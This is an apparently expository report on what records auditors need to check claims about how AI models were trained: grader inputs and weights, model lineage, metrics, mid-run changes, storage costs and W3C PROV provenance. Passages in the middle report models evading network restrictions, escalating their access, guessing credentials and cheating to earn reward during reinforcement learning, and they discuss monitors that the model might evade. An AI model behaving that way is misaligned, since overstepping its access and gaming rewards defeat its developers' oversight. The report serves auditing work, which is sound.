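Here gᵢ is a grader, xᵢ is exactly the text or data that the grader received, and wᵢ is the weight on its score. An auditor needs the graders and weights to check a claim such as "We never penalised refusals", and needs every xᵢ whose weight is not zero to check that "No grader saw the chain of thought". The second claim still allows a grader with zero weight to read the chain of thought, and developers want monitors to read it.

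For each grader, the record should contain its code or prompt, its version, and the template that assembles its input. The record should also include the environment's version, because changing a task's tests changes what the reward measures. If engineers fix a coding task's weak tests halfway through a run, an auditor who later finds cheating will want to know which attempts took place before the fix.

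The Apertus reinforcement learning stage used 349,300 prompts, and programs calculated the rewards. One program compared mathematical answers with known solutions, another checked formal constraints on the wording of an answer, and code earned a reward only if it passed every test. The team chose not to use a length penalty, which lowers the reward for long outputs. If such a penalty counts the tokens in the reasoning, the reward depends on the chain of thought even though no grader interprets the text, so whether a grader "saw" the reasoning depends on what the developer means by the word.

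Discarding attempts can have a similar effect. If the training code drops every attempt whose reasoning runs too long, the reasoning influences training even though no grader scored it. The record should identify which attempts changed the weights and give the reason for leaving out the others.

Some influences on a model are never expressed as scores. In the last stage of the 8B model's training, the model answered a prompt, and a grader read the answer alongside the charter and wrote advice on how to follow the charter more closely. The training code added this advice to the prompt and measured how it changed the probability of each token in the original answer. It then trained the model to give similar probabilities without the advice. A record of only numerical rewards would omit this stage completely, so the auditor needs the advice, the version of the charter that the grader read, and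 the prompt templates, which the team revised by hand between runs.

The team left this stage out of the released 70B model because in their experiments it seemed to harm the larger model, especially in mathematics. But the 70B model's score for alignment with the charter had already risen by 21.3 points during DPO, when the grader used general criteria rather than the charter. A good score on a charter test therefore doesn't show that the developer trained the model on the charter.

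After the release, the team found that the harm came from a difference between two runs in the settings of the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Comparing the recorded settings would have exposed the mismatch. Another reason to include the tokenizer and chat template in the minimum record is that they mark where the reasoning ends and the answer begins.

The record must also identify the parent checkpoint precisely. In December 2025 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute, released Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which Data Phoenix describes as the original Olmo 3 reinforcement learning run with 21 more days of training on 224 GPUs. An auditor of the new model needs to know where the run resumed and that all earlier training is part of the model's history. A model's name doesn't reliably identify a checkpoint, because developers can replace the files behind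 it. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study that compares open models stage by stage, addresses this by pinning each checkpoint to a hash of the downloaded files.

### Decisions as events

Files and settings do not show why somebody made a change or who agreed to it. Ojewale and colleagues propose recording these reasons and approvals together with technical events in one time-ordered trail. Training software would automatically log technical events, for example when fine-tuning starts, an epoch (one pass through the data) ends, an evaluation finishes, or the program saves a checkpoint. The entries would include the code version, dataset version, settings, metrics and a checksum of the model. After release, further entries would record changes to prompt templates, safeguards and the share of users who get a new version, to show how the deployed product's configuration drifts.

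People would write three more types of event. An Approval records that someone authorised something, such as a dataset or a release. A RiskWaiver allows a departure from a normal control, within limits of time or scope. An Attestation is a statement about something like licensing or whether an evaluation was complete. Each includes the person responsible, a rationale or statement, the models or datasets concerned, any constraints, and the supporting documents.

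Every event, technical or human, has the same core fields: an identifier, a time, the system and the person or program that produced it, the event type, the model, the dataset, the deployment, and a free-form field for details. Further fields make later tampering detectable. An auditor can use the core fields to check whether the evaluation came before the approval, or whether a setting changed after a waiver expired. The scheme also allows profiles, which add required fields and rules for a particular sector. For example, a profile might require an Approval before any deployment can finish, so that software could flag a missing one automatically.

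Waivers would be particularly useful for checking claims that something was not used in training. Suppose an engineer lets a grader read the chain of thought for two days to find a bug. If a waiver names the engineer, the run and the end date, an auditor who later finds two days of exposed reasoning can match it to a decision. If there is no waiver, the exposure was either accidental or deliberately left unrecorded.

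The framework has large gaps in its coverage of reinforcement learning. In its worked scenarios, a bank adapts somebody else's model into a mortgage chatbot, and a hospital adapts one into a note-writing assistant. Ojewale and colleagues mention reward models only as intermediate products of human feedback and define no event for an environment, a grader or a reward. The core fields have room for only one model, so they can't record its parent. A developer could put all this in the free-form details, but then each team would describe it differently and no standard query would work. The dataset field is also less informative in reinforcement learning, because the prompts are fixed in advance but the model writes the text it learns from during training.

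A profile could fill these gaps if it included events for registering each version of an environment, registering each version of a grader with its prompt and input template, changing a reward weight, and grading an attempt. There would probably be many grading events, since one stage of Apertus 8B produced 2.9 million scores. Ojewale and colleagues warn that trails with millions of records need search tools. It would therefore make sense to keep individual gradings in a separate bulk file and have one event in the trail point to it.

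### A worked example: "no grader saw the chain of thought"

An auditor could test this claim with three tables.

| Table | Fields |
|---|---|
| lineage | child model, parent model, kind of parent (weights or data), run that produced the child |
| episodes | episode, run, reasoning text, total reward, whether the episode changed the weights |
| grader_calls | episode, grader, version, exact input, score, weight in the reward |

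Human raters count as graders here, so preference comparisons need rows too. The query first collects the released model and every model its weights descend from. It then checks, for each episode that trained any of these models, whether a grader's input shared text with the reasoning.

```sql
WITH RECURSIVE history(model) AS (
    SELECT 'released-model'
  UNION
    SELECT l.parent
    FROM lineage l JOIN history h ON l.child = h.model
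    WHERE l.kind = 'weights'
)
SELECT e.run_id, g.grader, g.version,
       COUNT(*) AS checked,
       SUM(CASE WHEN shares_text(g.input_text, e.reasoning_text)
                THEN 1 ELSE 0 END) AS exposed,
       SUM(CASE WHEN g.input_text IS NULL
                  OR e.reasoning_text IS NULL
                THEN 1 ELSE 0 END) AS missing
FROM episodes e
LEFT JOIN grader_calls g
       ON g.episode_id = e.episode_id
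      AND g.weight IS DISTINCT FROM 0
WHERE e.used_in_update IS NOT FALSE
  AND e.run_id IN (SELECT l.run_id
                   FROM lineage l JOIN history h
                     ON l.child = h.model)
GROUP BY e.run_id, g.grader, g.version;
```

Blank fields count against the claim. If nobody recorded a grader's weight, the query treats that grader as active, and it reports an episode with no recorded grader as missing. When a model answered without reasoning, the reasoning field should hold an empty string rather than no value, so that auditors can tell this case from one where the reasoning wasn't kept.

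The auditor should write the function `shares_text` to look for long runs of words that appear in both the reasoning and the grader's input but in neither the prompt nor the final answer. Models often draft their answer in the reasoning, so the reasoning can share text with the grader's input even when the grader has read only the answer.

Suppose the query returned these invented results:

| Run | Grader | Version | Checked | Exposed | Missing |
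|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rl-07 | unit tests | 3 | 410,000 | 0 | 0 |
| rl-07 | helpfulness | 11 | 88,000 | 0 | 0 |
| rl-07 | helpfulness | 12 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| rl-08 | (none recorded) | | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |

The claim is false, because version 12 of the helpfulness grader received the reasoning every time. The auditor can now ask what changed between versions 11 and 12. Even without that row, the claim would be unproven, because rl-08 trained the model on 5,000 episodes with no record of how they were scored.

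A missing grader is harder to spot when the other graders for the same episode are recorded. An auditor can find it by comparing the weighted sum of the recorded scores with the total reward used in training. If the weighted sum is 0.7 and the total reward was 0.5, an unrecorded term subtracted 0.2.

Without the exact input to the grader, an auditor could not check the claim, and every row would fall in the last column. The auditor could still read the input template and the grader's code, but those show only what the developer meant to send, and graders at both Anthropic and OpenAI have received more than staff intended. Losing any of the other fields would do less harm. Without grader versions, for instance, the auditor could still find the exposure but would struggle to date it.

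Storing all this text takes relatively little space. At about four bytes per token, the ten trillion tokens that Redwood Research's reviewer imagined for one OpenAI training run would take up 40 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives, though several graders reading the same text would multiply the figure. A developer could also keep the transcripts and templates but store only a hash of each grader input. The auditor would rebuild the input without the reasoning, hash it and compare the two hashes. A match shows that the grader received exactly that text, as long as the software made the original hash from what it sent. A mismatch could mean that the grader saw the reasoning, but a stray space would also cause one.

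If the query finds exposure, the auditor next needs to know how much it affected training. Redwood's reviewer suggests taking the average difference between graders' scores with and without the reasoning and dividing it by the standard deviation of the reward. This requires a working copy of the grader as well as a description of it. The auditor also needs to know the denominator of any published percentage. In April, Anthropic put the exposure of Mythos Preview at about 8% of episodes, while *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* gives 5.1% from the August report. With a row for each episode, an outsider could work out why the figures differ.

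A clean result would not rule out every route from reasoning to a grader. A program might summarise the reasoning in new words before passing it to a grader, and a search for shared text would miss that. Reasoning can also lose its markers, and code that hides only marked reasoning would then let it through. The Apertus team used one image dataset whose creators had removed the boundaries of the reasoning passages, and had another model restore them in about 2.7 million examples. The query above also follows only parents by weights. To cover models that wrote training data, the auditor would delete the line that restricts the kind of parent, but would first have to list any ancestor with no training records, because the query would skip it without warning.

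### Other claims

The same method gives the following records for other common claims.

| Claim | Records needed | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| "We trained the model on our published principles" | Dated version of the document; prompts that contained it; resulting examples or feedback, with quantities for each run | Whether it changed the model's behaviour |
| "We kept this material out of training" | Hashes of the files consumed; filter version and threshold; counts in and out for each run | Paraphrases and copies that the filter cannot recognise |
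| "People taught the model what they prefer" | Rater instructions; what the screen showed; all raw judgements; share of judgements made by models | Why the raters chose as they did |
| "We trained the model to be honest" | Grader prompts; scores for each criterion; reward weights | Whether the grader could recognise a dishonest answer |
| "We never penalised refusals" | Every grader version and reward term; scores of attempts that contained refusals | Graders that dislike refusals without anyone having told them to |
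| "No grader saw the chain of thought" | Exact grader inputs; reasoning text; total rewards; full lineage | Indirect pressure through answers or through models that wrote the data |
| "The safety team approved this model" | Approval event naming the checkpoint, with reasons, conditions and the evaluations consulted | Whether the review was any good |

Auditors need both code and scores to check some negative claims, such as a claim that training did not penalize refusals. A grader's prompt may never mention refusals, yet the model behind the grader may consistently give them low scores. An auditor who only searched the prompts would miss this. Comparing the scores of attempts that refused with those of attempts that complied would reveal the gap, though the auditor would then have to decide whether the refusals deserved their low scores.

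### What the most open developers publish

Ai2 releases much of this material with its Olmo models. The release post for Olmo 3, Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, lists full training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs. Olmo 3 came out in November 2025 and version 3.1 in December. Ai2 (2026) announced another fully open family, Olmo Hybrid, in March 2026. Three separate lines of alignment training start from the same Olmo 3 7B base model. One aims at explicit reasoning, one aims at conversation, and one applies reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first.

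Outsiders already use the checkpoints. *Represented but misread* (2026) tracks how Olmo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 change during training, using the checkpoints their developers released after each stage. An auditor could use the same checkpoints to find the stage where an unwanted behaviour first appears, then concentrate on that stage's data and graders. A model's training history may still span several codebases. According to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's main training software handled everything up to supervised fine-tuning but did not yet fully support DPO or reinforcement learning.

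Marin, an open lab, is better known than either of the others for linking its decisions to its runs while they are under way. In Marin's retrospective on its 32B model, a training phase comes with a public discussion thread, the experiment file that ran it, and a link for browsing the data. Readers can see what the team was worried about and what outsiders told it at the time. This is close to the decision events of Ojewale and colleagues, but without the formal approvals. However, Marin 32B is a base model that has had no safety tuning or evaluation, according to its model card, which FriendliAI reproduces. It shows how to document pretraining, but it has no alignment graders to document.

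Apertus 1.5 came out in July 2026, and its developers plan to release version 2.0 in 2027, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* Its published material largely shows whether graders saw the model's chain of thought. The DPO and charter stages ran with reasoning switched off, so their graders had none to read. In reinforcement learning, some prompts had reasoning switched on, and programs calculated the rewards. An outsider can read the released training code to see whether those programs received the whole output or only the answer. For example, a program that enforces a word limit would push the model to shorten its reasoning if it counted the whole output. To be sure what happened during the training run, the outsider would also need the inputs that the programs received.

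Far fewer records are available for the models that wrote Apertus's training data. Xu and colleagues name these models, which is more than most developers do, but they also observe that even the strongest openly released models typically come without the data, code and recipes used to make them. An auditor can learn that Kimi-K2.6 wrote some of the reasoning that Apertus learned to imitate, but not whether a grader had ever rewarded Kimi-K2.6 for making its reasoning look good.

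## Which metrics and mid-run changes must be logged?

An auditor who has a row for every training episode can count almost anything, but has to know what to look for. Engineers have the same problem while a model trains, so they watch plots of metrics that the training code calculates at each step (one update of the weights). These plots take little storage and make changes easy to see. But engineers mainly use them to catch runs that are breaking down, and a model can learn to lie during a stable run.

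### What the usual curves can tell an auditor

In supervised fine-tuning, the main curve is the loss, the same average of −log p that pretraining lowers. A falling loss means the model is getting better at predicting its training text, so training on honest answers or on flattering ones can produce the same curve. A sudden jump is more informative because it often marks new data, a restart or a fault. In reinforcement learning, an auditor can learn very little from the loss because the model keeps generating new text to train on, and engineers mostly watch the reward instead.

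The total reward can rise while the model gets worse. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about reinforcement learning on one or a few GPUs, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma's first check for this pattern is to look at the separate components of the reward, which is impossible if the log contains only the total. The spread of rewards also matters because the same average can describe different situations. If each attempt scores 0 or 1 and the average is 0.5, the model may be solving every problem half the time, or it may always solve half of the problems and always fail the rest. Many training methods rely on differences in reward between attempts at the same problem. The second case has no such differences, so the model learns almost nothing with these methods.

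Developers often discourage a model from drifting too far from its starting point by subtracting a penalty from the reward. Training then tries to maximise

R − β · D_KL, where D_KL = Σₐ π(a|h) · log( π(a|h) / π_ref(a|h) )

Here h is the text so far, π(a|h) is the probability that the model in training gives to a as the next token, and π_ref(a|h) is the probability that a reference model gives to it. The sum covers every token in the vocabulary, and β sets the strength of the penalty. D_KL is the KL divergence, which is zero when both models give every token the same probability. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), the reference is usually a frozen copy of the starting model.

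The KL divergence from the starting model measures how much a model has changed but not in which direction. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to answer a prompt with "yes" or "no". If training raises the probability of "yes" to 90%, the divergence is 0.9·ln 1.8 + 0.1·ln 0.2, or about 0.37. It is the same if training raises "no" to 90% instead. An auditor therefore can't tell from the KL divergence alone whether a model became more or less willing to refuse.

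Training can also go badly while the KL divergence stays modest. In one experiment, *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on scores from written marking criteria. The validation score peaked at 0.795 at step 25 and fell to 0.629 by step 45, while the KL divergence stayed bounded. The KL penalty can fail too. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) studies rewards that the training code derives from the model's own output, such as its confidence, without checking the answer. In one setting, adding a KL penalty stopped the model's answers from growing to the maximum length, but they collapsed to very short ones instead, and final accuracy did not improve.

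To interpret a KL curve, an auditor needs the value of β, the method of estimating the divergence, and a hash of the reference model. If staff swapped in a newer reference model halfway through the run, the curve would drop towards zero even though the model being trained had kept moving away from its starting point.

Entropy, H = −Σ p log p, measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Engineers worry when it falls, because a model that is nearly certain of every token rarely samples alternatives. In the *Autorubric* experiment, entropy fell as the score declined. But *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) found that sudden reward collapses began with a sharp rise in entropy in both models it tested, so an alarm set only for falling entropy would have missed the rise.

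*Probe with Participation Trophies* points out that low entropy means only that the model can easily predict its own text, which may still be wrong. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) adds that entropy values are comparable only between models of similar accuracy. Training code also calculates entropy in different ways, so a log should include the formula as well as the value. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), for example, warns that its logged values are approximations.

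Output length is a crude metric, but it can expose a breakdown immediately. In one run with intrinsic rewards, accuracy peaked at 15.8% at step 20. The model then began producing answers of about 8,174 tokens, and accuracy ended at 8.3%. Slow growth in length is harder to interpret, since the model may be reasoning more carefully or padding its answers for a grader that gives long answers higher scores.

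The gradient norm is the overall size of the change that the training code calculates for the weights at a given step. Spikes are a sign of instability, but a low, steady norm doesn't necessarily mean the model is learning well. In the search-agent experiments, runs that rewarded only exact matches had the lowest gradient norms. In the plotted run with that reward, the model's entropy stayed high, whereas entropy fell under more generous rewards. The model's gradients may have been small because it was learning little.

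Evaluation scores at successive checkpoints come closest to what an auditor cares about, but small samples and selective reporting can distort them. Verma describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when the sample grew from 36 to 500. At a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points for 36 samples and 2 for 500. *Autorubric* reports the best of ten checkpoints and discloses that this selection rule was not fixed in advance. The log therefore needs every checkpoint's score, the number of questions and the rule for choosing which checkpoint to report. An auditor can also use the log to decide which steps to re-run, and a sudden bend in a curve is a good place to start.

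### How an average hides a fault

Suppose a run scores 10,000 attempts as 0 or 1 at each step, and the average reward is 0.600. One environment supplies 1% of the attempts, and the model succeeds there 30% of the time. Then the model finds a way to cheat in that environment and scores 1 every time.

| | Attempts per step | Reward before | Reward after | Standard error before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
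| All environments | 10,000 | 0.600 | 0.607 | 0.005 |
| Faulty environment | 100 | 0.300 | 1.000 | 0.046 |

The overall average rises by 0.007, which is hard to distinguish from chance, and anyone who noticed it would probably take it for progress. In the faulty environment, the rise is about 15 times the standard error, so logging just one extra number per environment would make the fault obvious.

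An average can also change when the model's behaviour has not. During the training of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic measured how often the model mentioned a grader that its prompt had not mentioned. The rate differed greatly between short and long episodes, and episode lengths shifted over the run. Anthropic therefore separated short episodes from long ones, and agentic coding from other tasks, and found that the rate in each group stayed fairly constant.

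### Reading transcripts at scale

Splitting the reward by environment won't reveal a cheat that occurs in one episode in 10,000, or a kind of misbehaviour that nobody thought to count. Finding these requires reading the transcripts, and there are far too many for people to read.

Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning. Tools based on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarised the transcripts, then summarised those summaries, and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Several researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

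This review found that in about 0.05% of episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions and download data that would shortcut the task. It succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes. The summarising tool also flagged the model in about 0.2% of episodes for escalating its access within its environment. At a rate of 0.01%, a sample of 300,000 transcripts would contain about 30 cases, far more than people could expect to find by reading transcripts by hand.

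The method depends on the summaries, which can omit the relevant detail. An auditor could check for this by reading transcripts that the tool did not flag, but at such low rates would have to read thousands of them. Screening the whole sample again with a different model would be more practical, provided the developer has kept the text. Transcripts also contain only what the model wrote. Anthropic examined the model's internal activations and found a small number of episodes in which the model had considered how a grader would score its work without writing this down.

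By the time it trained Mythos 5.1, Anthropic was sampling episodes at every training step. It used Claude Opus 4.8 to flag attempts to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task and to judge whether the cheating had earned a reward. On a large family of coding environments, Mythos 5.1 had a rewarded cheating rate of about 0.06%, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Attempts were far more common, and in the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent of those models, Opus 4.8 flagged roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, depending on which model was being trained.

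The rate also depends heavily on which episodes the developer counts. One classifier looked for misuse of credentials, such as searching for passwords that the model should not have. It never flagged Mythos 5.1 in a fixed set of older environments, but it flagged 0.43% of episodes across the full training mix, which included newer environments. Anthropic also built a separate test in which the model faced a login screen without a password. Mythos 5.1 tried to guess the credentials every time, as did the other Claude models tested. These results can all be correct because the classifier flagged only clear-cut cases and few training tasks gave the model a reason to guess. A logged rate is of little use to an auditor unless the log also records the classifier's version and instructions, the environments it covered, and whether it counted attempts or only successes.

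Anthropic built the login test because staff doing manual review fairly early in the run had noticed that some computer-use environments were rewarding this kind of guessing. An audit then flagged around half of the computer-use environments for encouraging or allowing hacks. The company had checked the environments before using them, but with older models that were not capable enough to find some of the hacks. It removed the flagged environments from future runs until it could improve them. An auditor of Mythos 5.1 would want to know how long the flagged environments stayed in that model's training.

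### The starting configuration is only a plan

A settings file records what the staff intended when they started the run, but what happens afterwards can be quite different, as the best-known public training log shows. In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a base model with 175 billion weights, along with all its notes on the development process. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) explains that the log shows how much human work a run needs when the hardware or the training becomes unstable.

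The plan for training OPT-175B was to raise the learning rate, which controls how large each update is, over the first 2,000 steps and then lower it steadily to a tenth of its peak. But *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that the loss repeatedly diverged. The team lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. Early in training, it also reduced the limit on gradient norms from 1.0 to 0.3. It tried a different optimizer (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates) but switched back when progress soon stalled. It also moved to a newer version of its training software during the run. Hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts and, by the team's estimate, more than 70 automatic ones.

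Restarts complicate the record because they can leave logged steps that did not contribute to the final model. If a run fails at step 10,000 and the team resumes from step 9,000 with a lower learning rate, the logs will contain two versions of step 9,500, and only the second will have contributed to the released weights. Each logged step therefore needs a branch identifier, and each restart needs the hash of the checkpoint it resumed from.

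The OPT logbook is valuable but slow to search. It runs to 114 pages, according to a technical reference page, *OPT-175B*. The same page gives dates for the run that span 63 calendar days, while Susan Zhang, the OPT paper's first author, put the training time at 56 days. The page's author had not searched the logbook to explain the difference. With a structured log entry for each stop and restart, a reader could resolve it quickly.

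Data mixes also change mid-run. According to Marin's retrospective on its 8B model, the team adapted the training phases to changing timelines and available data rather than planning them in advance. One unplanned phase used a new data mixture from 4.78 trillion to 11.1 trillion tokens, about half of the model's total.

OPT-175B and Marin 8B are base models, but developers also change runs during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company paused higher-risk environments for pre-release models for several weeks. It built a classifier to monitor them, with modifications to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it, and then resumed most of the training, though some environments stayed paused. For any model in training at the time, a list of environments made at the start would be wrong for part of the run, and episodes before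 and after the pause would have been monitored differently. An auditor would need the dates, a list of the affected environments, and proof that the classifier's output did not enter the reward.

### Recording each change as it happens

*Interactive Training 2* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents open-source software that logs changes to a training run as they happen. The training code declares which settings may change and which actions someone may request. A person, a script or an AI agent can then submit a request, such as lowering the learning rate. The request waits in a queue until the training code reaches a control point between steps, where the software checks it, applies it and logs the result.

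Each request's record contains its source, action type, arguments, identifier and time. A separate record contains the result, with an error message if the request failed. Because the software applies accepted changes before the next step begins, an auditor can tell which steps used the new setting. In one example, an AI agent asks for a checkpoint at 6:01:46, and two seconds later the journal records a saved checkpoint at step 200 with an evaluation loss of 0.2709. If a requested number is outside the permitted range, the software changes it to the nearest permitted value, so an auditor should check both the requested value and the one that took effect.

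Zhang, Pan and colleagues demonstrated the software on five small training workflows, with GPT-5.5 as the agent. Each workflow had several rounds, and every round started with a fresh model. The agent took no part in the first round of each workflow.

| Workflow | What the agent could change | Rounds and length | Successful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying the sentiment of film reviews | Learning-rate schedule, optimizer settings, gradient limit | 11 × 1,000 steps | 88 |
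| Mixing sources of sentiment data | Weights of three sources and three classes, learning rate | 11 × 2,000 steps | 399 |
| Small GPT with separate rates for its parts | 27 learning rates | 11 × 3,000 steps | 355 |
| Small GPT with two optimizers | Both learning rates, momentum, weight decay | 11 × 3,000 steps | 137 |
| Reinforcement learning on Countdown | Learning rate, KL and entropy settings, sampling temperature, difficulty | 8 × 100 iterations | 228 |

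In the reinforcement learning workflow, the agent took about one successful action for every three iterations, counting requests such as saving a checkpoint as well as changes to settings. An auditor would learn very little about such a run from its starting configuration. As AI agents take over more of this work, developers can expect many more changes per run than the OPT engineers made by hand.

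The paper notes that training pauses while the agent composes its response, and that the software can't yet handle a response that arrives after training has moved on. Each application has to check its own custom actions, and permissions and value limits don't guarantee that a change is safe. For high-stakes use, Zhang, Pan and colleagues call for approval gates, resource budgets, rollback policies and task-specific safety checks. The journals they released omit step-by-step metrics, hardware and elapsed time, so outsiders can't compare the agent's changes with the full training curves.

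The software has further gaps for an alignment audit. It logs only changes made through it, so an engineer who stopped the run, edited the code and restarted would leave no request in the journal. Some of the OPT changes, such as the software upgrade, would probably have happened that way. Developers should therefore also record the code version and full settings at every start. Requests don't have to include a reason, although the journal does include the agent's plans and reflections. The approvals and waivers that Ojewale and colleagues propose would supply reasons for changes that people make. None of the five workflows let the agent change a grader, but a developer could add this by registering the grader version, the reward weights and the list of environments as settings. An alignment auditor would most want to see changes to these settings. Even with these additions, the records would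 not show whether the developer had kept the logs of failed runs.

### What to keep whole, sample or hash

Some types of record need far more storage than others, and this difference largely determines what a developer can keep. A hypothetical run might train a model with a trillion weights for 1,000 steps of 10,000 episodes each, or ten million episodes in total, with an average of 20,000 tokens per episode. A full training state takes about 14 bytes per weight: two for the weight itself, four for a more precise copy, and eight for two running averages that the widely used Adam optimizer keeps.

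| Record | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Text of every episode | 10 million × 20,000 tokens × 4 bytes | 0.8 TB |
| Probability the model gave to each token it wrote | 200 billion tokens × 4 bytes | 0.8 TB |
| 100 metrics for every episode | 10 million × 100 × 4 bytes | 0.004 TB |
| Weights alone, once | 1 trillion × 2 bytes | 2 TB |
| Full training state, once | 1 trillion × 14 bytes | 14 TB |
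| Full training state at every step | 1,000 × 14 TB | 14,000 TB |
| Hash of the state at every step | 1,000 × 32 bytes | 32 kilobytes |

One full training state takes up as much space as the text of 175 million episodes, so a developer with room to save even one has no good storage reason to discard transcripts. It should keep all of the text, each grader's scores and the log of changes. Even if three graders each received a full copy of every episode, their inputs would add only 2.4 TB.

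Full training states are worth keeping at the start and end of each stage and just before any major change, such as a new grader or a different set of environments. Twenty full states would take 280 TB. Between those points, the developer can save the weights alone, which are enough to test how the model behaved at that point but not to resume the run exactly. For every other step, the developer can save a hash of the full state, so that an auditor who recreates a deleted state can check whether it matches the original.

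Internal activations are better suited to sampling. If one layer of the model produces 10,000 numbers per token at two bytes each, saving that layer's activations for the whole run would take 4,000 TB. The developer can instead calculate activations for selected episodes, even after the run, if it has the text and the weights from that stage. Model-written reviews of transcripts are also suited to sampling, because they take a lot of computing time to produce, though little space to store. The sample should include episodes from every environment and every part of the run, since a purely random sample might contain almost nothing from a small environment.

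Routine housekeeping is likely to cause much of the loss of evidence. *Twelve quick tips for designing AI-driven HPC workflows* (Alnasir, 2026), a guide for researchers who share large computing clusters, recommends keeping only the outputs needed for audit or reuse and deleting temporary files automatically. This is sensible when disks are filling up, but it depends on someone having already decided what an audit will need. Otherwise, grader inputs could be mistaken for temporary files, and a clean-up script could delete them the same night.

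## What do workflow-provenance standards supply?

A developer that keeps its datasets, grader inputs, checkpoints and change logs will probably store them across several systems. An auditor who starts from the released model then has to work out which file led to which. Scientists who run long chains of computations have the same problem, and they call a record that links the steps workflow provenance. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, adopted the usual standard for such records, PROV, in April 2013.

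### Entities, activities and agents

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes any history in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a dataset, a checkpoint or a written policy. An activity, such as a training run, takes place over a period of time and acts on entities. An agent, such as a person, an organisation or a running program, bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity.

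Relations connect these items, and four of them cover most of what happens in a training run:

- `used`: an activity began to use an entity.
- `wasGeneratedBy`: an activity finished producing an entity.
- `wasDerivedFrom`: an entity is a transformed or updated version of another, or someone built it from the other.
- `wasAssociatedWith`: an agent had a role in an activity. This relation can also name a plan, which is an entity that sets out the steps the agent intended.

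Entities need fixed aspects because things change. W3C gives the example of a car driven from Boston to Cambridge. The car in Boston and the car in Cambridge can be two entities, and the drive is the activity that used the first and generated the second.

Similarly, if a developer records the training from each checkpoint to the next as a separate activity, only the steps that shaped the final weights lie on a path back from the released model. An auditor can then set aside the abandoned branches, even in a run with as many restarts as OPT-175B had.

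### A preference-training run as a graph

In an invented example, raters compare pairs of answers from a fine-tuned model, following version 4 of a rating guide. The developer fits a reward model to their comparisons. An engineer called Maria then uses the reward model in reinforcement learning to produce model 12. During that run a monitor also reads the chain of thought, but its score has zero weight in the reward. In PROV-N, W3C's notation for human readers, the main relations look like this:

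```
used(ex:rating, ex:guide-v4, -)
used(ex:rating, ex:sft-model, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:comparisons, ex:rating, -)

used(ex:fit-reward, ex:comparisons, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:reward-model, ex:fit-reward, -)

used(ex:rl-run, ex:sft-model, -)
used(ex:rl-run, ex:reward-model, -, [ ex:weight="1" ])
used(ex:rl-run, ex:monitor, -, [ ex:weight="0" ])
wasAssociatedWith(ex:rl-run, ex:maria, ex:run-plan)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:model-12, ex:rl-run, -)

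wasDerivedFrom(ex:model-12, ex:sft-model)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:model-12, ex:reward-model)
```

The first line means the rating activity used version 4 of the guide. The prefix `ex:` marks the developer's own names, and a dash stands for a time the developer left out. A full record would also declare each item separately, with details such as a file's hash.

Suppose an auditor wants to know which instructions the raters followed when they made the judgements behind model 12. The auditor starts at the model and follows `wasGeneratedBy` and `used` edges in turn:

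```
model-12 → rl-run → reward-model → fit-reward → comparisons → rating → guide-v4
```

The auditor can then open version 4 of the guide, check its hash, and look for an instruction to raters to favour confident answers. A second branch of the search runs through `sft-model`, which may have had its own raters and guide.

PROV keeps `used` and `wasDerivedFrom` as separate relations, which is why the record can say that the run used the monitor without listing model 12 as derived from it. W3C compares this to an artist who mixes paint but never applies it to the canvas. The artist used the paint, but we would not normally say that the painting came from it. PROV has no test for derivation, so whoever writes the record decides, and someone who sincerely believed that a grader had no influence would leave out its `wasDerivedFrom` line. An auditor checking whether any grader saw the chain of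 thought should therefore follow the `used` edges and look up the weight of everything they lead to.

PROV can also describe where a record came from. A bundle is a named set of PROV statements that counts as an entity, so someone can record who wrote it and when. A developer and its cloud provider could each write a bundle about the same training run, and an auditor could look for discrepancies between them. W3C illustrates bundles with two accounts of one of its own documents. One is a record W3C could keep for auditors, linking each published draft to the publication request that had to precede it. A developer could link a model's release to its safety approval in the same way.

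### Software that builds the graph

PROV has no terms for machine learning, so researchers have added some. *Provenance Data in the Machine Learning Lifecycle in Computational Science and Engineering* (2019) presents PROV-ML, which has classes including an experiment, the execution of a learning process and the type of stage within it. *Workflow Provenance in the Lifecycle of Scientific Machine Learning* (2020) explains how to fill in such a record. Engineers first specify each step with its inputs, parameters and expected outputs. They then add a hook, a short call to the recording software, before and after the step in the code. During the run, the hooks send the actual values to a database that links them to the specification.

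Prospective provenance is the specification of a workflow, and retrospective provenance is the record of what happened when it ran. Keeping both would help auditors identify mid-run changes, because they could compare the planned learning rate with the one the training code used. This works only if the hooks that record the learning rate run often enough to catch the change.

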